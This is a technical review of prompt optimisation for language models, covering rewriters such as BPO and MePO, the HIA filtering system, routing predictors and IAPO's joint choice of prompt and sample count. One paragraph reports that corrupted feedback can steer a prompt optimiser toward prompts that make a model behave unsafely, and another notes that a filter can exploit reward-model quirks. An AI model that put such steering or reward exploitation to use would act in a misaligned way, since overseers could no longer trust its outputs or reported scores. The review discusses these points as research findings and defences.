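Training data for rewriters often comes from the strongest models, as BPO's came from ChatGPT. *Rethinking Prompt Optimizers* (Zhu, Zhou et al., 2025) argues that this can backfire with small response models. A strong model tends to write long prompts full of instructions, and a small model may miss the main point or reason at such length that it reaches a wrong answer. The paper shows examples in which GPT-4's rewrites lead small models to give incorrect or irrelevant responses.

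To find out what makes a prompt work for a small model, Zhu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B rewrite 5,000 questions five times each and answer every version. DeepSeek-R1 scored the answers and, where the scores for the original and a rewrite differed by more than four points, described what made the better prompt better. From these descriptions and earlier work, they settled on four merits: clarity, precision, a brief guide to the reasoning, and preservation of the original information.

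They then had Qwen2.5-7B rewrite prompts with these merits in mind and kept a rewrite only if its response scored above 8 and beat a response to the original. This gave 40,151 pairs of prompts. They used DPO to train another copy of the same model to prefer the rewritten prompt in each pair, and called the trained copy MePO. The loss has the form of the Bradley-Terry formula, but it compares two prompts instead of two responses and replaces each one's reward with the change in its log-probability since the start of training.

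The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks of reasoning, science and mathematics questions, all with answer keys.

| Response model | Original prompt | BPO | FIPO | MePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 69.67 | 71.47 | 72.89 | 74.37 |
| Tulu2-7B | 41.05 | 43.84 | 45.97 | 48.37 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.15 | 35.59 | 34.02 | 38.17 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.77 | 52.96 | 53.15 | 57.07 |

MePO did best with every model, and a judge's preference for detail doesn't affect these scores. Despite the warning about strong models, BPO and FIPO, which both learned from prompts that strong models wrote, beat the original prompts on average with all four small models. Such prompts can mislead a small model on particular questions and still help overall.

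The four merits may not explain MePO's lead, because MePO also has a newer base model than BPO, more training data and a different training method. In MePO's training data, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the responses to the rewritten prompts, but the responses to the original prompts came from older collections, some written by a GPT-3.5 model. Some rewrites may have won because a better model answered them.

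### Whether larger models gain less

If a strong model already understands a badly written request, rewriting should add little. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization* using EvoPrompt, which combines and alters instructions over several rounds and keeps the one that works best on training examples. On SST-5, where models sort film reviews by sentiment, EvoPrompt improved accuracy by 12% for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, 5.9% for the 72-billion version, and 1.1% for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. The researchers report similar trends on their other datasets.

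Three prompt optimisers, including BPO, improved DeepSeek-V3's scores by an average of 0.86% on classification and 1.04% on summarising and simplifying text. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average improvements were 1.16% and 2.03%. These percentages are relative, so DeepSeek-V3's 1.1% improvement on SST-5 was a rise in accuracy from 56.0% to 56.6%, or three more correct answers in a test of 500. BPO slightly lowered both models' accuracy at sorting news articles.

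Zhou and colleagues suggest that small models benefit from hints that large ones don't need. For example, one optimised prompt described the text as a "news article", where the original just said "text". But their tasks have short, clear instructions, which leave less to improve than a user's vague request.

Other results show no steady decline in benefit as models get larger. With Llama-2-chat, BPO's lead was about the same at 7 and 70 billion parameters when GPT-4 judged, but smaller at 70 billion when Claude judged. LLPO helped Qwen2 most at 1.5 billion parameters, less at 0.5 billion, and not at all at 7 billion. *CAPO* (2026), which optimises prompts under constraints such as a length limit, reports the highest accuracy within the limits for a middle-sized Qwen2.5 model, with 7 billion parameters. Singla and colleagues expect better models to gain more, because such models are better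 at following complicated prompts.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, October 2026) is the most recent test, and compares six optimisers on eight inexpensive models. Every search started from the same one-sentence instruction and looked for a fixed prompt. The score was the share of 559 new chess puzzles that a model solved completely.

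| Response model | Starting prompt | Best optimiser | Significant gain | Tokens written per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.84% | 5.90% | no | 12 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.27% | 9.30% | yes | none (picks from a list) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47% | 10.44% | yes | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63% | 12.28% | no | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49% | 16.28% | yes | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30% | 33.87% | yes | 14 |
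| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72% | no improvement | no | 1,529 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.90% | 32.74% | no | 8,227 |

Prompt optimisation did not significantly improve the weakest model or the two strongest, and a model in between improved the most. Luna and Muse Spark already wrote long passages of reasoning before each move, so a better prompt may have had little to add, though two models are not much evidence. One optimisation method, which adds solved examples to the prompt, cut Luna's score to 23.20%, a drop larger than the best gain in the study.

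The smaller gains are uncertain. Lesort and colleagues made 47 comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, so one or two could look significant by chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro's gain was significant with only one of the six optimisers. They also tested three of the models that had improved in short games against a chess engine, and the optimised prompts did not significantly improve the quality of the models' moves.

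The study also tested each model's best prompt on the other models. Of 49 transfers, 31 raised the score, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged. Flash Lite's best prompt lowered the scores of five of the seven other models, while the best prompt from Jev, one of the weakest models, raised the scores of all seven. A developer who switches response models therefore has to test the prompt again.

The number of responses may also matter. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) argues for choosing the prompt and the number of samples together. A later section discusses this approach.

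### Rewrites that change the request

Rewriting a prompt can improve the response but also change what the user asked for. Cheng and colleagues studied 500 of BPO's rewrites and give three examples of errors. In one, "Open up a discussion about a given topic" became a request to discuss the future of artificial intelligence. In another, a request for a short essay on the Second World War became a request for a detailed one. They trace this error to training data in which people had preferred a response that ignored the prompt's constraints. In the third, the user supplied a passage about dolphins and asked for five facts from it, but the rewrite dropped the passage.

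BPO also changes some requests on purpose. For example, it turns a question about how to hot-wire a car into one about how to prevent car theft. In summarising tasks, it tends to rewrite the passage as well as the instruction, which Cheng and colleagues list as a limitation.

Repeated rewriting can make the drift worse. Cheng and colleagues applied BPO five times to a question about what would have happened if Alan Turing had not cracked the Enigma code. By the third round, BPO had added the suggestion of a longer war and more casualties. By the fifth, the question had become one about a chain of events in which the code stayed unbroken and the Holocaust "could have been prevented". They present the example as a prompt becoming more specific and complete. Across the 80 test questions, the rewritten prompts' lead over the originals grew for four rounds and dipped slightly in the fifth.

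These studies measure drift only indirectly. Cheng and colleagues don't report how often BPO changes the meaning of a request, and win rates reflect everything a judge likes about a response, including its faithfulness to the request. Zhu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare original and rewritten prompts without seeing any responses, and it preferred the rewritten ones in 95.75% of cases on one dataset and 97.9% on another. This comparison measures how well the prompts are written, not whether the rewrite keeps the original meaning. Because nearly every rewrite beats the original, the comparison may also be of little use for choosing among rewrites.

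If the reward model reads the rewritten prompt together with the response, a rewriter can earn a high score by turning a hard question into an easy one. Reward scores for different prompts also can't be compared reliably. Trivedi and colleagues avoid both problems by scoring every response against the user's original prompt.

Every pair used to train MePO treats the user's own prompt as the worse one, so the training data contains no case where the right choice is to leave the prompt alone. Preserving the original information is one of the four merits, but the training pairs still favor rewriting. BPO, according to Cheng and colleagues, usually leaves a prompt unchanged if it is already good. LLPO puts its additions in a separate system prompt, so the response model still receives the user's exact words, though the additions can push the response in the wrong direction.

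Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* that corrupted feedback can steer a prompt optimiser toward prompts that make a model behave unsafely, even when the stated aim is to be helpful. They suggest using several independent scores to guide the optimiser and investigating when these disagree sharply.

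## Scoring rewritten prompts before any response exists: the HIA system

A rewriter like BPO can turn one request into many candidate prompts, but the developer then has to choose which to send. DRPO chooses by generating and grading a response to every candidate. HIA (Heuristic-Guided Inference-time Alignment), which Nakamura, Mahmud and colleagues released in August 2025, instead predicts the grades and generates responses only for the prompts with the highest predicted grades.

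### From 128 prompts to one response

HIA handles a request in five steps:

1. The prompt optimiser writes N versions of the user's prompt (128 in the experiments).
2. A heuristic reward model predicts the score that a response to each version would get.
3. A top-K filter keeps the K versions with the best predictions.
4. The response model answers those K prompts.
5. A reference reward model scores the K responses, and HIA returns the best one.

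The "best" response is the one closest to a target set of values for attributes such as verbosity or coherence. In one of the paper's examples, the owner of a medical spa wants step-by-step instructions for using a device called the Ensculpt Neo on a client. The target is a coherence of 4, the top of the scale. The winning rewrite is a request for clear, logically organised instructions from an expert in medical aesthetics, with concise, connected steps. The response model wrote a numbered protocol under headings, and the reference reward model scored it 4 for coherence.

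Two of the five best candidate prompts that the paper also lists for this request contain a mistake. One begins "I have a company" and the other asks how to "set up the company", although the spa owner asked for neither. The instructions to the prompt optimiser include a worked example about starting a company, so the wording probably came from there. The heuristic reward model can't catch this kind of error because it reads only the rewritten prompt, and a question about the wrong subject can still get a coherent answer.

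It is less clear whether the reference reward model could detect this. According to the comments in the published pseudo-code, the model receives the response with the rewritten prompt, but the code itself passes it the original prompt. It could compare the response with what the user asked only if it received the original.

### A trained model, not a rule of thumb

The heuristic reward model is a trained model as large as the reference reward model. For each attribute, Nakamura and colleagues fine-tune two copies of ModernBERT-large, a language model designed for reading text. They describe both copies as 500-million-parameter models, though their table of model details lists 396 million for each. The reference model receives the prompt and the response, while the heuristic model receives only the prompt and the name of the model that will write the response. The heuristic model's input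 is therefore somewhat shorter, with at most 256 tokens of prompt instead of a prompt plus up to 512 tokens of response.

Three of the attributes, verbosity, complexity and coherence, come from the HelpSteer datasets, which hold 55,000 prompts with responses that people rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The other attributes measure how closely a response matches left, centre or right political views, on a scale from 0 to 5. The reference reward models for these were trained on pairs of texts from different political communities on Reddit, using the Bradley-Terry formula. Nakamura and colleagues then rescaled the scores to spread them evenly over the range.

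Training the heuristic reward models took about 100,000 samples for each HelpSteer attribute and 200,000 for each political attribute. A developer who switches to a new response model would need new samples from it. If every sample required a fresh 512-token response, 100,000 samples would total about 51 million tokens before the system served any users. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that covering many response models could become costly, but say the expense is manageable if the developer knows the target models in advance. All their experiments used a single response model, so the results don't show whether giving the predictor the response model's name helps it adapt to different models.

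### Exact matches and near misses

Nakamura and colleagues use "goal completion" to mean an exact match on every attribute. They also report the maximum error, which is the largest miss on any attribute, and the Euclidean distance, which combines all the misses. A response that misses one attribute by one level and another by two has a maximum error of 2 and a distance of √(1 + 4), or 2.24. With only one attribute, the maximum error and the distance are equal.

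In the experiments, each target is a random value from the attribute's scale. A fifth of the coherence targets are therefore 0, which the paper defines as an incoherent or illogical response and which few users want.

Because the targets are random, a response can also match by chance. On HelpSteer's five-point scale, a response written without regard to the target matches it 20% of the time with one attribute, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. On the six-point political scale, the rates are 16.7%, 2.8% and 0.5%. When Nakamura and colleagues took a single response from the response model to the user's original prompt, it matched the target 21.7%, 4.0% and 0.3% of the time on HelpSteer, and 17.7%, 3.3% and 0% on the political attributes, all close to chance.

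### Results with a single response

Llama 3.3 70B generated the prompts and the responses. Nakamura and colleagues ran each setting with three random seeds, using 100 prompts per seed. They compared HIA's filter with one that keeps rewrites at random, using three ways of producing the 128 rewrites. Best-of-N generates them all in one batch. Greedy search generates 32 in each of four rounds and gives the prompt optimiser the best earlier prompt and its score. Beam search runs for two rounds and follows two prompts at once.

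The table gives goal completion in percent when the response model answers one prompt (K = 1). The first number in each cell is for random choice and the second is for the heuristic filter.

| Attributes in the target | Best-of-N | Beam search | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, one | 24.0 → 31.0 | 25.3 → 30.0 | 26.7 → 30.0 |
| HelpSteer, two | 4.5 → 6.3 | 4.3 → 6.3 | 7.7 → 8.3 |
| HelpSteer, three | 0.7 → 2.3 | 1.3 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.7 |
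| Political, one | 17.0 → 20.7 | 25.0 → 21.0 | 24.3 → 21.0 |
| Political, two | 3.7 → 3.3 | 4.7 → 3.3 | 6.0 → 8.3 |
| Political, three | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 1.0 | 0.3 → 0.7 |

The best-known result, in the first cell, is a rise of seven points, which Nakamura and colleagues report as a 29% improvement. With the filter, the more elaborate searches also lost their advantage on single HelpSteer attributes, where best-of-N did slightly better than beam or greedy search.

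For goal completion, the table doesn't support their claim that the improvement is common to both domains. The filter raised goal completion in 12 of the 18 comparisons, lowered it in five and left one unchanged. It rose in eight of the nine HelpSteer comparisons, but in the political ones it rose in four and fell in four. Two of those four falls were with single attributes, where there are enough exact matches for the results to be informative. If the filter had no effect and the comparisons were independent, 12 or more of the 17 that changed would be rises about 7% of the time.

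The individual differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. In the first cell, random choice scored 24.0 with a standard deviation of 4.3, and the filter scored 31.0 with a standard deviation of 3.0. Each run had 100 prompts, so its completion rate must be a whole percentage, which makes it possible to work out the separate scores. The three random-choice runs scored either 18, 26 and 28 or 20, 22 and 30. If the standard deviations follow the same formula as elsewhere in the table, the filter's figures fit two runs of 28 and 34 but no set of three. Some settings therefore probably had only two runs. Another reported average, 4.5, can't come from three whole numbers either. The worse filtered run did no better than the best random-choice run.

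The political falls are no more certain. Beam search lost four points, but its unfiltered runs had a standard deviation of 5.9.

The filter improves the two error measures more consistently. Maximum error fell in 16 of the 18 comparisons, with one tie and one rise, and Euclidean distance fell in 17. These comparisons overlap, since they use the same responses and the two measures are identical for single attributes, but so many improvements are unlikely to be due to chance. The improvements are modest, though. For single HelpSteer attributes with best-of-N, the average error fell from 1.31 to 1.24. Responses that always scored 2, the middle of the scale, whatever the target, would have an average error of 1.2.

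The filter seems to make large errors rarer without reliably producing more exact matches. In political beam search with one attribute, for example, exact matches became less common while the average error fell only slightly, from 1.54 to 1.52.

### Why random choice catches up

Nakamura and colleagues also raised K, the number of prompts that the response model answers, to 16. As K approached 16, choosing prompts at random began to beat the heuristic filter. This was clearest with best-of-N, where it happened in both domains and on all three measures. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that it happened because the heuristic reward models don't approximate the reference models closely enough and because randomly chosen prompts produce more varied responses.

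The coupling proof shows that poor approximation can't cause this by itself. The survivors must also resemble each other or share the same errors. The spa example fits, since all five of the best candidates ask for clear, organised, step-by-step instructions and would probably get similar responses.

Shared errors are especially harmful when the aim is to hit an exact value. Suppose a random rewrite hits the target 20% of the time, independently of the others. On half of all requests, the heuristic score works well, and each rewrite that passes the filter hits 50% of the time. On the other half, the score is consistently a level too high or too low, and each rewrite that passes hits 5% of the time. With one response, the filter hits on 27.5% of requests and random choice on 20%. With 16 responses, random choice hits at least once on 97% of requests and the filter on only 78%, because on half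 the requests nearly all the rewrites that pass the filter miss in the same way.

The K = 1 results suggest that HIA's filter is weak enough for this to matter. An outcome that is a hit 24% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.43, so the seven-point rise is a gain of about 0.16 standard deviations. Perfect selection among 128 normally distributed candidates would gain 2.59 standard deviations, which puts the correlation between heuristic score and outcome at about 0.06. This estimate is rough because hits and misses aren't normally distributed and only the variation among rewrites of the same request should count. But by the earlier calculation, even with a correlation of 0.1, the filter would do worse than random choice at K = 16 once the survivors shared 17% of their variance.

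Nakamura and colleagues propose more fine-tuning on better data, which should help with consistent errors but not with near-duplicate prompts. In *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models*, the same group later takes the number of responses into account when choosing the prompt.

### What the rewrites cost

At the length limits, 128 rewrites and the single response they lead to come to 33,280 tokens. The methods that chose at random had the same allowance, but a developer choosing at random would need only one rewrite for each response. One rewrite and one response take 768 tokens, so HIA uses 43 times as many tokens as the method it is compared with in the first cell of the table. Even 16 random rewrites, with a response to each, would take only 12,288 tokens, or 37% of HIA's total. They should also give better results. At K = 16, unfiltered best-of-N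 did at least as well as HIA, and HIA should do no worse with 16 responses to choose from than with one. In the paper's main configuration, where the same 70-billion-parameter model writes both the prompts and the responses, the filter therefore uses more compute than its benefit justifies.

The method can still pay if the prompt optimiser's tokens cost less. Let q be the price of one of its tokens divided by the price of a response token, and count costs in full-length responses. Each 256-token rewrite then costs q/2, and HIA's total cost is

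64q + K

Suppose that M unfiltered rewrites, with a response to each, would match HIA's quality. They would cost M × (1 + q/2). HIA is the better buy when

q < (M − K) / (64 − M/2)

The table gives this limit for K = 1. The last column assumes shorter rewrites, because the winning prompt in the spa example has 58 words, or roughly 75 tokens.

| Unfiltered rewrites needed to match HIA (M) | Highest q, 256-token rewrites | Highest q, 75-token rewrites |
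|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 17% |
| 8 | 12% | 40% |
| 16 | 27% | 91% |

M is probably near the low end. If a single unfiltered rewrite completes the goal 24% of the time and the outcomes are independent, at least one of two rewrites will complete it 42% of the time, well above HIA's 31%. Some targets are hard to reach with any wording, so the second attempt adds less than this, but M would be much more than 2 only if it added very little. With M = 2 and full-length rewrites, a developer using Claude Opus 4 at its launch price of $75 per million output tokens would need a prompt optimiser that costs less than about $1.19 per million.

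Even the small prompt optimisers that Nakamura and colleagues have in mind may not meet these limits. If compute per token is roughly proportional to model size, an 8-billion-parameter rewriter would use about 11% as much per token as the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which is too much unless M is around 8 or the rewrites are short. A 1-billion-parameter rewriter would use 1.4%. Their appendix compares rewriters while keeping the large Llama as the response model, but the main results all come from the large rewriter. A small model's prompts may be worse, or more alike, so M would have to be measured again for each rewriter.

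Writing fewer prompts may be the easier way to save computation. Under the normal model used earlier, cutting N from 128 to 16 would keep about 68% of the filter's benefit at K = 1 and remove seven eighths of the computation spent on rewriting. Scoring adds little, because a heuristic reward model reads the prompts with less than 1% of the arithmetic that the 70-billion-parameter model used to write them.

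### Outcomes the experiments leave out

All of these results depend on the reference reward models, which score the final responses and, when K is greater than 1, also select them. The heuristic reward models imitate these same models, so if a reference reward model has a quirk, HIA can exploit it and improve the reported results. The evaluation included no human judges, who could have detected this.

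Nakamura and colleagues left out helpfulness and correctness, even though HelpSteer has ratings for both, because the reward models they trained on those ratings were noisy and depended less on objective features of the text. The remaining attributes mostly concern style. This is a serious gap for the spa owner, because instructions for a medical device can be coherent and still wrong. The response gives about ten steps, including one on setting the energy level, and HIA doesn't check whether any of them are correct.

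They also assume that the response model never refuses a request. They chose Llama because its models had the lowest refusal rates among local models on SORRY-Bench, a test of how models handle unsafe requests. Another response model might refuse to write something strongly partisan, but a heuristic reward model trained without refusals would still predict a good score for the prompt.

### How predictable a response is from its prompt

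HIA is one of several systems that predict response quality from the prompt. Most of the others do this for routing, which means choosing which model should answer a request.

Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of such predictions directly in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*. They took 4,000 prompts, a quarter each from coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat. Five response models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered every prompt 32 times, and the average reward of the 32 responses was the number to predict. The predictor used an off-the-shelf model to convert each prompt into 1,024 numbers, and a linear formula, fitted on half the prompts, to turn these into a predicted reward.

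The table shows R² on the other half of the prompts. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means worse. Each cell gives the range across the five response models.

| Reward model | All prompts | Coding | Mathematics | Instruction following | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
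| GRM-2B | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.61 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| InternLM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

An R² of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, which would make an excellent filter if it held among HIA's candidates. But much of the accuracy comes from telling one kind of request from another, and it often drops within a category. HIA's candidates are all rewrites of a single request, so they differ far less than two mathematics problems do. HIA also needs to predict the score of one response, which varies by chance more than the average score of 32 responses.

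The routing results suggest the same thing. Hasanaliyev and colleagues compared their router with one that was given each prompt's category and used the best model for that category. Their router did better overall with two of the reward models and about equally well with the third. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, where the reward was whether the answer was correct, their router came close to the category-based one but did not beat it. Knowing the subject was enough to match their router there, but it would not help choose among rewrites of one prompt, which all have the same subject.

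They point out that prediction might have failed entirely, because the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't put the scores for different prompts on a common scale. In practice reward models seem to learn one anyway, perhaps because they see many prompts with only a few responses to each. This problem may help explain why HIA's filter didn't consistently raise goal completion for the political attributes. The reward models for those attributes learned from comparisons, while the HelpSteer ones learned from people's absolute ratings.

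*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains its predictor on human votes from up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena comparisons instead of a reward model's scores. Like HIA's heuristic reward models, the predictor uses only the prompt and the identities of the models that might answer. It outputs a Bradley-Terry score for each of 130 models. On 41,507 held-out comparisons, it predicted votes much better than the site's overall ranking did. A router that sent each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score reached 1389 points on the Arena's leaderboard, against 1364 for Gemini-exp-1206, the best single model available to it. A 25-point lead means winning about 54% of the time.

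Larger predictors helped, but not dramatically. Frick and colleagues tested six sizes on LiveBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers.

| Predictor's parameters | Router's LiveBench score |
|---|---|
| 135 million | 56.2 |
| 360 million | 54.9 |
| 0.5 billion | 57.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 58.4 |
| 3 billion | 57.8 |
| 7 billion | 59.3 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best single model in the comparison, scored 59.2 without a router, and only the largest predictor narrowly beat it. Making the predictor about 50 times as large raised the score by three points.

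Choosing among models is also easier than choosing among prompts. In the basic version of Prompt-to-Leaderboard, only score differences between models on the same prompt are meaningful, so a developer couldn't use the scores to compare two rewrites. Frick and colleagues fix this in another version by including "both bad" votes, which anchor the scale so that a high score means the response is likely to be good, not merely better than another model's. A prompt filter trained on human votes would need a similar anchor.

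Zooter, an earlier router, shows most clearly how much a predictor loses by not reading the response. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built it from an 86-million-parameter model in *Routing to the Expert*. According to *Doing More with Less* (2025), a survey of routing methods, Zooter learned to imitate a reward model called QwenRM. Lu and colleagues tested both on 26 sets of questions, with six 13-billion-parameter models available to answer. QwenRM, which read all six responses and picked one, had the best score on 67% of the sets. Zooter, which read only the prompt, had the best score on 44%, and the model that Lu and colleagues treat as the best single one had it on 31%.

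Zooter's advantage over a single model depends on the measure. WizardLM, another of the six, came first on only 25% of the sets but had a slightly better average rank than Zooter, 1.83 against 1.94. Reading the responses is an advantage only if the reward model is good enough to judge them. Zooter beat two weaker reward models that read every response but came first on less than 20% of the sets.

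The survey also describes Tryage, which uses a small model to predict how well each of several specialised models will do. Tryage picked the ideal model 50.8% of the time, compared with 23.6% for GPT-3.5, but according to the survey, its developers give no explicit criteria for which model counts as ideal.

Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, predict how much a request would benefit from extra computation. For coding and mathematics, they do this by predicting the chance that a single response will be correct. For chat, they predict how likely a method that uses more computation is to produce a better response than one that uses less. In some settings, the predictor is a small network that takes as input the response model's internal state after it has processed the prompt, so it adds almost no computation. In others, the predictor is a fine-tuned version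 of the response model.

The table compares each predictor's error with the error of a constant guess and the lowest possible error. The fourth column, calculated from these figures, is the share of avoidable error that the predictor removed. Accuracy is how often the predictor correctly classified a request as above or below the median, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Task | Constant guess | Predictor | Lowest possible | Avoidable error removed | Accuracy |
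|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 66% | 74% |
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 60% | 84% |
| Chat, small or large model | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 33% | 72% |
| Chat, simple or guided generation | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 33% | 72% |

Prediction is weakest for chat, the closest of these tasks to what HIA does. Damani and colleagues used predictions to decide how many responses to generate for each request. At the same quality, this reduced computation by up to 50% on coding and mathematics, but by at most 10% on chat. Even perfect predictions would have reduced it by only 15% to 25% on chat.

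On coding problems, one version of their method did worse than giving every request the same number of attempts when the budget was large. If each attempt succeeds with probability λ, the attempt after the first b adds λ(1 − λ)ᵇ to the chance of solving the problem. When λ is 50%, the seventh attempt adds about 0.8 percentage points. If the predictor wrongly gives an impossible problem a 1% chance per attempt, the first attempt appears to add 1 percentage point, and each of the next twenty appears to add more than 0.8. The model never solved half of the coding problems, so small overestimates like this could use up much of the budget.

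Damani and colleagues avoided this in a second version by grouping requests with similar predictions and giving every request in a group the same number of attempts. At every budget, that version beat giving all requests the same number of attempts. A prompt filter could similarly discard the rewrites with clearly poor scores and choose at random among the rest. This would lose some of HIA's gain at K = 1 but keep a more varied set of rewrites at K = 16. Nakamura and colleagues compared only the two extremes, strict ranking and purely random choice.

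## Why the best prompt for one response may not be best for many

HIA ranks prompts by the predicted score of a single response, and its advantage disappeared as the number of responses approached 16. This ranking can fail even with exact scores, because the prompt with the best average response may not produce the best result from a group of responses. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents IAPO, a framework that chooses the prompt and the number of responses together.

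IAPO tests a fixed list of instruction prompts on training queries, then uses the best one for every request from users with the same preferences and budget. It doesn't rewrite each request, so the compute used for testing is spread over all later requests.

### A vote among ten responses

For questions with short answers, a developer can use majority voting instead of a reward model. The response model answers the question N times, and the program returns the most common answer.

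Mahmud and colleagues give an example with two prompts and two queries. With Prompt 1, the model answers the first query correctly 40% of the time and the second 90% of the time. With Prompt 2, it answers each correctly 62% of the time. For a single response, Prompt 1 is better, averaging 65% against 62%.

With ten responses, the number of correct ones, X, follows a binomial distribution. If each response is correct with probability θ and a tie counts as half a success, the vote succeeds with probability

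V(θ) = P(X ≥ 6) + ½ P(X = 5)

For Prompt 1 on the first query, P(X ≥ 6) is 16.6% and P(X = 5) is 20.1%, so the vote succeeds 26.7% of the time.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, one response | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| Prompt 1, vote of ten | 26.7% | 99.9% | 63.3% |
| Prompt 2, one response | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Prompt 2, vote of ten | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% |

Voting moves each success rate away from 50%. Prompt 1 has little room to improve on the second query and loses 13 points on the first. The ranking reverses with only three responses, when Prompt 1 averages 66.2% and Prompt 2 averages 67.7%. As the number of responses N grows, Prompt 1's average approaches 50% and Prompt 2's approaches 100%.

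The calculation assumes that a correct answer needs more than half the votes. In practice it only needs more votes than any other answer. If the wrong answers to the first query were split evenly among three alternatives, at 20% each, the correct answer, at 40%, would usually win a large vote, and Prompt 1 would approach 100% too. So predicting how a prompt will do under voting requires knowing whether its wrong answers agree, as well as its success rate on each query.

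*Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) gives an example from grade-school mathematics. A "step-back" prompt, which asks the model to identify the relevant principles first, leads to the right answer 64% of the time and to one particular wrong answer 35% of the time. The plain instruction "Let's think step by step" leads to the right answer 60% of the time and to each of two wrong answers 20% of the time. The step-back prompt is more accurate with one response and with three (70.9% against 69.6%), but less accurate with five (75.7% against 76.9%).

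Liu and colleagues compared eight prompting strategies on six models and six benchmarks. Some elaborate prompts were best with few responses, but with many responses, the plain step-by-step instruction had the best average across benchmarks for every model. About 80% of the results for individual models and benchmarks followed this pattern. The difference was often small, though. They calculate that with unlimited votes, Qwen2.5-7B would reach 88.2% with the plain instruction and 87.6% and 87.2% with the next two prompts, so using either of those instead would lower the score by at most one percentage point.

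Mahmud and colleagues found a similar reversal when they tested three hand-written prompts with Llama 3.3 70B on about 300 mathematics problems. The prompt that did best with few votes fell behind another as the number of votes rose.

### The best of several responses

Best-of-N can reverse a ranking for a different reason. Consider a steady prompt whose responses score 7 or 5 with equal probability, and a variable prompt whose responses score 9 a fifth of the time and 4 otherwise. The steady prompt has the higher average, 6 against 5. The expected best scores are

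steady: 7 − 2 × 0.5ᴺ
variable: 9 − 5 × 0.8ᴺ

| Responses N | Steady prompt | Variable prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 6.50 | 5.80 |
| 4 | 6.88 | 6.95 |
| 10 | 7.00 | 8.46 |

The variable prompt overtakes the steady one at N = 4 because best-of-N discards its many poor responses and keeps the occasional excellent one.

Only variation between responses to the same query helps in this way, not variation between queries. If a perfect checker picked a correct response whenever there was one, Prompt 1 from the voting example would succeed on 81.5% of queries with two responses and Prompt 2 on 85.6%, although Prompt 1 is better with one response. A second response adds more when the success rate is 62% on every query than when it is 40% on half of them and 90% on the other half.

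The best choice also depends on the penalty for generating each response. If the penalty is 0.6 points, the best option is a single response to the steady prompt, for a net score of 5.4. The variable prompt nets at most 4.64, with three responses. If the penalty is 0.1 points, the variable prompt nets 7.47 with 11 responses, and the steady prompt nets at most 6.48. In this second case, a developer who chose the prompt by comparing single responses, and only then chose the number of responses, would pick the steady prompt and miss the better option.

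Mahmud and colleagues compared two prompts on 1,000 queries from a dataset about helpful and harmless responses, with N up to 24. The better prompt and the best N both changed with the weight given to helpfulness.

### Searching for the prompt and the number together

Testing every prompt at every N would take a lot of responses. The problem resembles choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, so researchers call each option an arm. In TRIPLE, the prompt selection method from *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024), each arm is a prompt, and the developer has a fixed budget for finding the best one. In IAPO, an arm is a prompt together with a number of responses, so 25 prompts and up to 32 responses give 800 arms.

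Sequential halving is a standard way to divide a fixed budget of evaluations. *FIESTA* (2019) illustrates it with four language-processing models and 16 evaluations. Each model gets two evaluations, the worse two models drop out, and the remaining two get four more each. Dividing the evaluations equally would have given each model four and wasted many of them on weak models.

IAPO's training algorithm, PSST (Prompt Scaling via Sequential Trimming), adapts this procedure:

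1. Divide the budget, counted in generated responses, equally among the rounds. The number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the number of arms, rounded up, so 800 arms need ten.
2. For each prompt still in the search, take its surviving arm with the largest N. Pull it by picking a random training query and generating N responses. Every prompt gets the same number of pulls.
3. Score the responses and use them to estimate the value of every surviving arm, after subtracting costs.
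4. For each set of user preferences, rank the arms and drop the worse half.
5. Start the next round with the survivors, and continue until each set of preferences has one arm left.

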